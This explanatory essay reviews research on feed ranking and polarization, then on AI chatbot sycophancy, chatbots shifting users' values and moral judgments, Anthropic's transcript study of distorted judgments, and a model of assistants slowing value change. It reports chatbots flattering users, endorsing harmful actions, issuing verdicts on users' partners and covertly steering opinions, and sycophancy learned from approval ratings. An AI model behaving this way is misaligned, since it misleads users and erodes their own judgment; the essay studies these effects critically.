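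Suppose that half of all party posts attacked opponents before ranking, and that parties raised the share to 80% in response to it, as the Polish party said it had. The ranked feed puts attacks near the top, so they make up 85% of the party posts a reader sees. If researchers move her to a chronological feed, attacks still make up 80%. The experiment measures the effect of that five-point difference, but ranking has raised her exposure by 35 points. Her attitudes might hardly change even if ranking had transformed political speech, because the treated and comparison groups both read posts written for a ranked feed.

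The feed experiments also did not aim to measure norms. A party might attack more because it expects its rivals to attack and its supporters to demand a reply. To detect a change in norms, researchers would have to survey these expectations repeatedly across a whole platform or country, because one user's feeling thermometer rating cannot show it.

The null results are evidence against claims of large effects. If a ranked feed quickly made its readers much more hostile, three months without one during a bitter election should have measurably reduced hostility among thousands of people. The harm may still come through a change in the whole platform, but that claim needs support from other data, because otherwise no experiment could count against it. Researchers could compare how parties wrote before and after a change in ranking, or compare countries that the change reached at different times.

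Facebook's spokespeople cited similar evidence in its defence, saying that some partisan divisions in the United States had grown for decades before the company existed, and that polarization had not risen everywhere Facebook was popular. The company had an interest in saying so, and neither point addresses the parties' complaint about what they had to post to be seen. But both points make it harder to treat ranking as the main cause of polarization.

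If ranking had caused all the hostile posts on X, the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues suggests that its effect on readers over a week would be around two degrees on a 100-degree scale. The effect could be larger if it built up over years, or if hostility spread from X into newspapers and conversations, but a week-long experiment cannot show either.

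## Agreeable chatbots and the willingness to make amends

A social media feed selects from posts that other people have written, but a chatbot writes its reply for one user, often based only on that user's side of the story. Suppose a woman leaves an old friend off the guest list for her birthday, and the friend is hurt. Most people would expect her to consider the friend's side, take responsibility for her share of the trouble and try to repair the friendship. She knows this and would expect the same of them. This norm of repair requires her to consider whether she was entitled to leave her friend out, but not to apologise if she was.

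Many people now ask chatbots about such quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers reported having serious conversations with AI instead of people, and nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from it. The researchers tested whether a chatbot that takes the user's side makes people less willing to make amends.

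### Training on approval

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user beyond what the facts or good advice warrant. Earlier research mostly measured agreement with false claims, such as "Nice is the capital of France". Cheng and colleagues study approval of the user's actions and self-image. This approval can even contradict what the user says. For example, a chatbot may answer "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you".

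Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgments of their replies. In a common method, people choose the better of two replies to the same message, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to write replies that this model scores highly. Suppose people choose the reply that takes the user's side 55% of the time, other things being equal. Even if none of them wants flattery in general, the scoring model learns to score agreement slightly higher, and after many rounds of adjustment the chatbot may agree much more than 55% of the time.

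*AI is so sycophantic there’s a Reddit channel called ‘AITA’* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that a paper from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, concluded that sycophancy was probably due in part to people preferring sycophantic replies. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that in 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering, and admitted that it had focused too much on short-term user feedback.

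### Eleven models and their human yardstick

Cheng and colleagues first compared 11 models with people. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others vote on who was in the wrong. For the advice requests and the harmful actions, an LLM labelled the replies, and the researchers calculated:

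endorsement rate = replies that explicitly affirm the action / replies that explicitly affirm or reject it

They report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The underlying figures appear to be gaps in percentage points rather than relative increases. Humans answering the advice requests affirmed the action 39% of the time, and The Decoder reports that the models' rates were 38 to 55 points higher. The average gap of 48 points implies that the models affirmed the action about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as people.

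That rate includes only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved. For the median model, those were 885 of the 3,027 advice replies.

The Reddit result is harder to interpret. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, which fixed the rate at which humans sided with the poster at 0%. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases, but according to the preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), they had to choose between two verdicts, so random answers would have sided with the poster half the time. Individual models ranged from 18% to 79%, so some do seem to lean towards the user, but the advice requests are better evidence of a general tendency.

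The human baseline is also open to dispute. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepted the main findings but questioned the method in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a July 2026 letter to *Science*. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes his objection that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people talk in real life, where they also flatter each other. Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and neutral outsiders at once. They had compared the models with people who had no stake in the conflict, since users often see AI as neutral.

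That choice is reasonable for measuring bias. But to measure the effect on the norm of repair, the chatbot should be compared with the person the user would otherwise have asked. A loyal friend might take the woman's side as readily as a chatbot does, or might know both people and tell her to call.

### Changes in the models during 2026

Cheng and colleagues tested their models between March and August 2025, and developers have since released newer ones. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which users asked what to do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. Across all the conversations, the rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's answer and 9% when they didn't. Users pushed back most often in conversations about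 relationships.

Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial conversations about relationships for training. Claude produced two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles, so this part of the training did not rely on users' approval. The company then tested its models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic notes that it cannot say how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many things change between models. It also relied on its own model as the grader. Its percentages are not comparable with those of Cheng and colleagues because its classifier also judged other things, such as whether praise was proportionate.

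### Three experiments on personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues measured the effect on users in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 American participants. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts taken from a Reddit forum. The forum had judged the person to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with them. Some participants read a reply that affirmed the person's actions, and others read one that agreed with the forum.

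The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether the researchers attributed it to a human or an AI. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The agreeable version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

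Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they thought they were in the right. They also rated how much they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The average of these three ratings measured willingness to repair. The table compares participants who got the agreeable reply with those who got the critical one.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
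|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effect was smallest in people's own conflicts, which are the most realistic case. Neither the reply's tone nor its supposed source significantly affected either outcome, although participants trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI.

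Participants rated the replies of the chatbot that agreed with them 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted its competence and integrity more, and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would therefore reward the behaviour that made people less willing to apologise.

Cheng and colleagues also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received the critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the agreeable one. Writing a letter is closer to actual behaviour than giving a rating, but the study's preprint describes such letters only for imagined conflicts, so the recipients did not exist.

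Another exploratory analysis suggests a possible reason for the effect. The agreeable chatbot mentioned the other person less often, and in the live chats fewer than 10% of its replies raised that person's perspective. This may have kept users focused on themselves. However, the researchers had told one chatbot to defend the user and the other to find fault, and it is hard to explain why an action was wrong without mentioning whom it hurt. The analysis therefore doesn't show that leaving out the other person caused the effect.

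### Agreement compared with criticism

In the article's conclusions, "reduced" means lower than among people whom a chatbot had criticised. The experiments included neither a neutral chatbot nor a group without a chatbot. Suppose people would have rated their willingness to repair at 4.4 without any conversation. If the agreeable chatbot left them at 4.4 and the critical one raised them to 4.9, the experiment would show the same half-point gap, even though agreement had no effect. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral condition and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

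A later paper by an overlapping team, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), did include a neutral chatbot. The researchers removed validating language from its replies. In one experiment with 1,099 people, participants who had a single conversation with the agreeable chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. The experiment did not measure willingness to apologise, so it doesn't refute the *Science* result, but it suggests that some of the difference between the original groups may have come from the critical chatbot.

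It is also uncertain who was in the right in the live chats. Forum voters had judged the imagined conflicts, but nobody independently judged the real ones, which participants chose because they resembled deliberately ambiguous examples. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, in which case the critical chatbot gave them worse advice than the agreeable one.

### A belief about one quarrel and a norm about quarrels

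Even if the agreeable chatbot did make people less willing to repair, they may believe as firmly as before that wrongdoers should make amends. Someone who becomes convinced that she did nothing wrong has less reason to apologise. In the live chats, feeling in the right rose by 1.04 points and willingness to repair fell by 0.49. If each extra point of feeling in the right lowers willingness by about half a point, people's stronger belief that they were right would account for the whole fall.

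To detect a change in the weight people give to making amends, researchers would have to compare participants who felt equally in the right, much as Green and Chen compared decisions at equal levels of perceived risk. They could also ask participants about other people's quarrels. If the woman with the guest list still thinks that a stranger in her position should apologise, the chatbot has changed her view of her own case but not her view of when people should apologise.

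Shortly after a reply or a chat, people in the experiments said what they thought they should do, but the experiments did not record whether anyone later apologised. Someone who feels justified in the evening may think differently when they meet the friend the next day.

The norm itself would weaken only if many people acted on such advice, those they had hurt noticed that apologies had become rarer, and people then stopped expecting apologies or feeling that others expected them. No experiment has tracked these steps. Agreeable chatbots could speed up the change if both parties to a quarrel consulted one and each came away surer of being right, but friends and relatives who still expect an apology could slow it down. As with political speech, detecting such a change would require repeated surveys of people's expectations. Cheng worries that such advice will worsen people's social skills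 because AI makes it easy to avoid friction with others (Stanford University, 2026).

Ibrahim and colleagues come somewhat closer to measuring expectations. In an experiment with 592 people, those who had talked to the agreeable chatbot expected that getting a friend, partner or relative to understand them would take more effort, by 0.18 standard deviations. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, users of the agreeable chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people and did not differ measurably in intellectual humility. These changes in what people expect or enjoy in company are small, and they don't concern apologies.

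### Whether users would endorse the influence

Users choose to consult a chatbot, but they may not know that it is flattering them. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the agreeable chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Its wording may help explain this. In an example from Stanford University, a user asked about having pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. One model called his actions "unconventional" and said they came from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. Someone who wanted an outside opinion would probably object to being flattered instead.

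But some people want the comfort of an agreeable chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when users know about the flattery. All 2,610 participants discussed a conflict of their own with an agreeable chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the chat saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, others saw the same banner with a further warning about harm to relationships, and the rest saw no banner. Both warned groups trusted the chatbot less than the group without a banner,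 but they felt about as much in the right and were not reliably more willing to make amends. Because every group used the agreeable chatbot, the experiment does not test whether the original effect replicates, but it suggests that knowing about the flattery is not enough to undo its influence. The warned participants were also less willing to return to the chatbot, by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations, which is weak evidence that some users would not endorse its influence if they understood it.

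## Value judgments made with a chatbot's help

Talking to a chatbot can make someone surer that they were right in a quarrel without changing their values. To find out whether chatbots also change values, researchers can question people about their values before and after a conversation, or search existing conversations for signs of change. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, questioned 200 American adults. *Who's in Charge?* reports a search through 1.5 million real conversations with Claude.

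### Schwartz's circle of values

Rahman and colleagues used a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. The current version arranges 19 values in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, so people who hold one tend to hold the other, while values on opposite sides conflict. The values form four groups. Openness to change covers independence and new experiences, self-enhancement covers success and power, conservation covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence covers concern for other people and for nature. The first two groups have a personal focus, and the other two have a social focus. In this theory, a choice depends on how important each value is relative to the others, which is close to value weight.

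The questionnaire consists of 57 short portraits of people. Respondents rate each portrait from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Rahman and colleagues wanted to measure values three times without repeating a portrait, so they divided the questionnaire into three blocks with one portrait for each value. In a preliminary study of 100 people, scores from the blocks closely matched scores from the full questionnaire. The main outcome was:

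personal focus = average rating of 7 personal portraits − average rating of 10 social portraits

The other two portraits in each block don't clearly belong to either side. Someone who averages 3.6 on the personal portraits and 4.0 on the social ones scores −0.4, which is about what participants scored at the start.

### Neutral conversations about other people's dilemmas

The experiment had three phases, all in one session. In each phase, participants read a real dilemma posted on Reddit, wrote the poster at least 30 words of advice, and completed one block of the questionnaire. In each dilemma, the poster's interests conflicted with other people's. One concerned a better-paid job in another city, which would mean leaving a place that the poster and their partner both liked. Another came from a 23-year-old who had signed a tenancy agreement two hours from home, although his family relied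 on him for rent and for the care of a younger sibling with a learning disability.

The groups differed only in the second phase. Before writing their advice, three groups of 50 discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. Each model had instructions to act as a thinking partner and not to recommend an action or argue for any values. The other 50, the control group, read a fixed AI-written text that restated considerations already in the dilemma. Nobody used AI in the first or third phase.

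Relative to the control group, personal focus rose by 0.43 points after conversations with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. In standard deviations of the starting scores (d), these differences were 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37. If scores follow a bell curve, shifts of these sizes would move someone from the middle of the group to above 64% to 69% of it.

The shift came mainly from participants giving higher ratings to self-enhancement values, such as success. Their ratings for self-transcendence values, such as concern for others, hardly fell.

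After the third dilemma, the chatbot groups' scores differed from the control group's by −0.06 to +0.08 points, and the differences were not statistically significant. But the chatbot groups had not fully returned to their starting point. Their scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points, and a 0.11-point rise in the control group's score accounts for about a third of the narrowing. Working through several dilemmas may have moved everyone a little towards personal focus.

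Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's lasting ranking of values, which usually changes over years, from the values that are active during a particular judgment. They believe the conversations briefly affected the active values. Even a passing change in value weights could matter if it happened during an important decision. However, the researchers did not score which side the advice favoured. A participant may have rated success higher and still advised the poster to stay with their partner, so the study shows that reported priorities changed but not whether decisions did.

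It is unclear why all three chatbots moved people the same way. Rahman and colleagues point to earlier audits in which LLMs tended to express values typical of Western, educated and rich societies, which put more weight on autonomy and achievement. A simpler explanation may be that the chatbot groups had more time to think, since they spent about four minutes longer on the second phase. Thinking for longer, or talking to a friend, might have had the same effect, but the experiment included no group that did either.

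### What groups of fifty can show

With 50 people in each group, the estimates are imprecise. The reported significance level for Gemini implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.57 points, so the true effect could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate. Studies of this size also tend to overestimate the effects they detect, because a small effect usually reaches significance only when chance has inflated it. The results for the three chatbots agree, which is some reassurance, but less than three separate experiments would give, because all three comparisons use the same control group. If those 50 people happened to move unusually little in the second phase, all three estimates would be too high.

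The small groups are an even bigger limitation when testing whether the chatbots made people's values more alike. Rahman and colleagues found no detectable convergence in how participants ranked their values. But they could reliably detect only a change of at least about 23 degrees in the spread of people's positions around the circle, so they could easily have missed a modest convergence.

Compared with the control group, participants in the chatbot groups did come to differ less from one another in how pronounced their priorities were. Two people may both put concern for others first, one by a wide margin and the other by a narrow one, and such margins became more similar. This effect appeared only in the third phase, after the average shift had faded, and was partly due to growing differences within the control group.

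The advice did not become detectably more alike either. Participants reused words and ideas from their own conversations more than from other people's conversations with the same model about the same dilemma. But the conversations differed from one another because each model responded to what its user wrote. A study that measured only whether the advice became more uniform would therefore have missed the shared shift in reported values.

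### Chatbots told to take a side

Other experiments gave the model a position to argue for. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others used a writing assistant that ran on GPT-3, an early LLM, and suggested how to continue their text. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue that social media was good when helping some participants and bad when helping the rest.

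People who used the assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue for its side in a given sentence. Their opinions in a later survey also shifted towards that side. Among those whose assistant favoured social media, 45% called it good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. The effects on opinion were small (d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one), but with about 500 people in each group, the estimates are more precise than those of Rahman and colleagues. Few participants noticed the slant. Of those who already agreed with the assistant, 10% called its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. Rahman and colleagues cite a later study by an overlapping team in which warnings did not reduce the effect and an interactive assistant changed attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as fixed text.

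Two people who both value friendship can disagree about whether Facebook helps it, so an opinion about social media is not a value. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring values in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, which studied moral judgments. They asked 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Participants then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated the act above 5, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5.

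When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Two weeks later, it was 6.8 among the 47 participants who returned. When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later, although this comparison includes only 26 people. Ratings did not change significantly after the neutral conversations.

A weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where they would tend to drift anyway. When people rate something unusually high, their next rating tends to be lower even if nothing has happened in between, because the first one was partly chance. The scenarios in the neutral condition had average ratings near the middle to begin with, so they would show little of this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as an explanation, but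 randomly choosing which way the chatbot argued would have been more convincing.

Participants rated the two chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, and the paper also infers from this that they were unaware of the influence. That doesn't follow, since people can like someone they know is trying to persuade them.

Even if the effect is real, participants may have changed their view of the act rather than their values. The chatbot might have persuaded someone that the manager's relative deserved a second chance, which would make the promotion seem less unfair without making fairness less important. This distinction makes it hard to tell whether changes last longer when a chatbot takes a side, because Teng and colleagues asked about the same scenarios two weeks later, when participants could remember the arguments, whereas Rahman and colleagues measured general priorities after a new dilemma.

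### Reality, value judgment and action distortion

None of these experiments shows how often ordinary conversations put people's values at risk. *Who's in Charge?* addresses this question by distinguishing three ways in which a chatbot could lead people away from what they would otherwise believe, value or do. Its main example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest.

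In reality distortion, the person comes to believe something false, such as that the forest is degraded scrubland when it contains endangered species. In value judgment distortion, they have the facts right, but the chatbot subtly pressures them into a view that doesn't reflect their own values, such as that economic needs should outweigh environmental protection. In action distortion, they understand the forest's importance and want to protect it but have no time to write to the authorities, so they ask the chatbot to draft a public comment, and the draft fails to express their position. The first two distortions could also happen in the other direction, to someone whom a chatbot pressures into opposing the development. Their definitions depend on the person's own values, not on whether the forest should stay.

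Those values rarely appear in a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. They compare it to a patient's dependence on a doctor, who controls prescriptions and shapes how the patient understands the illness. This dependence makes harm possible, but harm occurs only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers their own interests. They rate the potential for distorted value judgments as mild if the user occasionally asks for the chatbot's opinion, moderate if the chatbot regularly decides what is right or wrong, and severe if the user systematically hands over moral judgment, as in "I only trust your ethical guidance".

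A conversation counts as actual distortion only if it contains a sign that the potential distortion occurred. For example, the user might say they regretted sending a message the chatbot wrote, or describe something they did because of a false belief.

### How often the potential appeared

The sample came from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving about 110,000. A larger Claude model then rated each of these from none to severe. In a test on 50 conversations, its ratings matched a human labeller's exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The rates are rough because confusing adjacent levels can change them considerably.

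| Type of distortion | Moderate or severe potential | Actual distortion found |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 7,200 conversations (0.48%) | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | 7,883 conversations (0.53%) | None |
| Action | 13,172 conversations (0.88%) | 0.018% |

Severe cases were much rarer. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distortion of value judgments or actions was rarer still, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

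About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of all use. Such potential was also more common when users showed signs of vulnerability, emotional attachment to the chatbot or dependence on it.

In a typical severe case involving value judgments, a user described a romantic partner and asked questions like "am I wrong?" The chatbot called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave, without asking what the user considered acceptable in a relationship. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts themselves and seldom disputed them.

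People also ask friends, priests and advice columnists whether they are in the wrong, and the analysis has no comparable rate for those conversations. The figures therefore do not show that people hand over more moral judgment than they would without chatbots. Some users may have compared the chatbot's verdict with their own view and kept their own view without saying so.

### The rise during 2025 and users' approval

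To study change over time, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because Anthropic keeps these for longer. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025.

The researchers could not identify the cause of the increase. Conversations about high-risk topics made up a growing share of the total, but this explains only part of the increase because the rate also rose within those topics. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharpest rise, but the rate grew over several months rather than jumping at their release. People may have grown more willing to confide in a chatbot. The rise could also be partly an artefact of who gives feedback. If better models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer users will complain about them, and personal conversations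 will make up more of the remaining feedback even if they have not become more common.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three types of distortion. Approval was also above average where users showed signs of having actually adopted false beliefs, which suggests that they had not noticed the beliefs were false. It was below average where users had acted against their values, since the researchers identified many of these cases by the user's regret. Approval after one conversation is weak evidence of endorsement, but it could still affect how developers train their models.

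The researchers also tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models gave higher scores to replies that took over users' judgments or decisions. These models are used in training to predict which replies people would choose. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts likely to elicit such replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They selected the replies that the preference model scored highest and checked how many encouraged the user to defer. Selecting the best from a larger number of replies imitates stronger training.

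The rate barely changed as the selection became stronger. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but selecting replies with it neither strongly encouraged the problem nor corrected it. This result is milder than the thumbs-up data might suggest, although the prompts did not represent normal use and the Claude model graded the replies inconsistently.

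### Why the search found no changed values

The researchers found no actual value judgment distortion in the 1.5 million conversations, but they warn against treating this as evidence that none occurred. Their method depended on users recognising the harm and saying so in the same conversation. Someone who adopted the chatbot's view and regretted it a month later would probably not return to that conversation to report it, and the researchers could not link conversations from the same person.

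A false belief is easier to find than a changed value because only the belief can conflict with known facts. If a user cancels a subscription because of an imaginary conspiracy, a reader of the transcript can see that something has gone wrong. People judge a change in their values by their new values, so the more completely a chatbot had changed someone's values, the less likely that person would be to complain.

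The classifier for these cases was also untested, because the researchers found no confirmed example of actual value judgment distortion to check it against. They report a below-average approval rate for this category in the thumbs data, which implies that the classifier flagged some conversations there, but without a confirmed example it is hard to know what it detected.

Anthropic supplied the conversations, employed two of the four authors, and used its own models to do the classifying. Outsiders cannot check the ratings because the conversations are private, but the researchers published their classification instructions so that others could apply them to other chatbots. The company had little commercial reason to publicise such findings, so deliberate understatement is less of a worry than the chance that Claude, as the rater, might have the same faults it was meant to detect. For example,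 a model that tends to give confident verdicts on people's partners may also fail to flag such verdicts when another version gives them.

### Small shifts and rare events

The experiment and the transcript study would each miss what the other found. At a rate of one in 1,300, the 150 people who talked to a chatbot in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues would be expected to produce about 0.1 cases of severe potential for reality distortion. They also discussed strangers' problems with a model instructed not to give verdicts, so they had little opportunity to hand over decisions about their own lives. Conversely, if every Claude user became slightly more focused on success for a quarter of an hour, the shift wouldn't show up in transcripts, because nobody would notice or complain and the researchers would have no comparison group to measure it against.

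A rare event can still affect many people. *Who's in Charge?* considers a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At the rates found for Claude, about 76,000 of those conversations would involve severe potential for reality distortion, and more than 500,000 would involve moderate or severe potential for value judgment distortion. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone, so 100 million conversations a day is plausible. Claude's rates may not apply to other chatbots, which behave differently and attract different users.

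Rates per conversation are also a poor guide to how many people are affected. If every conversation had a 0.53% chance of at least moderate potential for value judgment distortion, about 65% of people who have 200 conversations in a year would have at least one such conversation. But people who discuss their relationships with a chatbot every day probably account for a large share of the cases, while people who use it only for programming probably account for very few. The total number of cases could therefore reflect one-off verdicts for many people or deep dependence among a few.

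These possibilities have different consequences at the intermediate level. Tens of thousands of severe cases a day could greatly harm individuals without changing any social norm, because most people would never meet anyone affected. A small shift towards valuing personal success among most users could change what people expect of each other, but only if it lasted beyond the next task or returned so often that it rarely faded.

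## Whether passing shifts become lasting ones

In the 200-person experiment with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the shift in reported values was no longer detectable by the next dilemma. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment with a longer-lasting effect, in which brief conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average for at least two months. But that experiment changed beliefs about facts, which evidence can correct, rather than values.

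A shift in values could also last because chatbots learn from the people they influence. Developers train a model on texts and ratings that reflect people's values. The model's answers then influence people, and what those people write helps to train the next model or personalise the current one. A chatbot may therefore repeat a person's own opinion back to them as advice, when that opinion would otherwise have faded.

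This feedback loop can involve one person or a whole population. An assistant that remembers past conversations tailors its answers to what it has learned about its user, which could keep her tied to her past values. A company that trains one model on many users' conversations passes some users' opinions on to others, which could make people more alike.

### An assistant that remembers old values

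Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind model the personal version of the loop. Suppose an assistant has learned over several years that its user puts her career first. Then her father falls ill, and she begins to care more about her family. The assistant updates its picture of her slowly, so for a while its advice still fits her old priorities. Her values change, but more slowly than they would have without the assistant.

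The model represents values as numbers. V stands for the user's values, M for the assistant's picture of them, and E for the values that would serve her best in her present circumstances. The full simulations use 60 dimensions of value and 1,000 pairs of users and assistants, and they also include random exploration and the influence of friends. One pair and one dimension are enough for the main result. At each step:

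change in V = α × (M − V) + w × (E − V)

change in M = λ × (V − M)

Here α is how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its picture of her, w is how strongly circumstances pull her, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but they note that the term is unusual and that α can be seen as a type of influence.

Suppose circumstances change at a steady speed v. Eventually V and M also move at speed v, each some distance behind. For M to move at that speed, λ × (V − M) must equal v, so the assistant trails the user by v/λ. It therefore pulls her back by α × v/λ at every step. To keep her moving at speed v, circumstances must pull her forward by v plus that amount:

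w × (E − V) = v + α × v/λ

lag = E − V = v × (1 + α/λ) / w

This agrees with the paper's equivalent factor, (α + λ)/(λw). Tomašev and colleagues derived their theoretical results with help from Google's Gemini model and then verified them.

With v = 0.001, w = 0.05, α = 0.2 and λ = 0.01, the assistant trails the user by 0.1 and pulls her back by 0.02 a step. Circumstances must then pull her forward by 0.021 a step, which requires her to lag behind them by 0.021/0.05, or 0.42. Without the assistant, she would lag by 0.02. Each dimension in the simulations runs from −1 to 1, so 0.42 is about a fifth of the range.

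These figures describe an assistant that is persuasive and slow to learn. If it updated ten times as fast, the lag would be just 0.06. With the paper's default settings, where α and λ are both 0.1, the assistant only doubles the lag. The outcome depends heavily on the ratio of α to λ, and the paper's values for both are assumptions, not measurements of real assistants.

A lag also differs from lock-in because it ends if circumstances stop changing. The assistant's picture of the user catches up with her, its pull disappears, and she reaches the values she would have held anyway. With the settings above, the equations imply that she would need about 250 steps to close half the gap after a sudden change in circumstances, compared with about 14 without the assistant. Those 250 steps would be eight months if a step is a day, or about twenty years if it is a month. Tomašev and colleagues describe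 a strongly influenced population as trapped after a large shock, but that simulation ran for only 150 steps.

### The trust trap

A user might be expected to notice that her assistant is out of date and stop relying on it. In the model, the chance that she uses it depends only on how closely its picture matches her current values:

chance of use = exp(−5 × (V − M)²)

In the example, V − M is 0.1, so she uses the assistant about 95% of the time, although she is 21 times as far behind her circumstances as she would be without it. The gap she could notice, v/λ, does not depend on α, so a more persuasive assistant leaves her further behind without seeming to match her less well. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". Sycophancy makes the trap harder to escape because it hides even the small mismatch that exists.

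A real user could escape this trap more easily than the equations imply. In them, usage affects how well the user and assistant do in current circumstances, but not how strongly the assistant pulls the user. Someone who rarely consulted it would be pulled as hard as someone who consulted it all day. A real user could weaken the influence by closing the app, and a friend might tell her to.

### Whether circumstances decide which values are best

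Tomašev and colleagues treat norms as ways of solving coordination problems, so they assume that people whose values fit current conditions do better. This lets them count slow change as a disadvantage. The assumption is plausible for a town that faces regular droughts and comes to value saving water. But if a government begins to punish its critics, people who value obedience may prosper while people who value liberty do not. In the model, E has then moved towards obedience, and an assistant that keeps its user attached to liberty makes her "maladapted". Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish helpful change from harmful change, and that loyalty to older values may sometimes protect people, for example when human rights are eroding.

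The lag does not depend on this assumption. In the example, the assistant keeps the user 0.40 away from her baseline. Whether that gap is a value distortion depends on whether she would endorse it, not on whether her values keep pace with society's.

One proposed remedy does depend on the assumption. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the assistant's pull should weaken whenever the user's values lag behind her circumstances. The assistant would then have to estimate E, which means judging which values suit the age she lives in. Updating M faster requires no such judgment, since the assistant only has to identify what she values now, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that very rapid updates could make the system swing back and forth.

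### Institutions that slow down with people

People also create many of their own circumstances, through laws, workplaces and customs. In an extension of the model, institutions move towards the population's average values at a rate κ. If outside forces alone would change circumstances at speed v, the actual speed is:

v / (1 + (κ/w) × (1 + α/λ))

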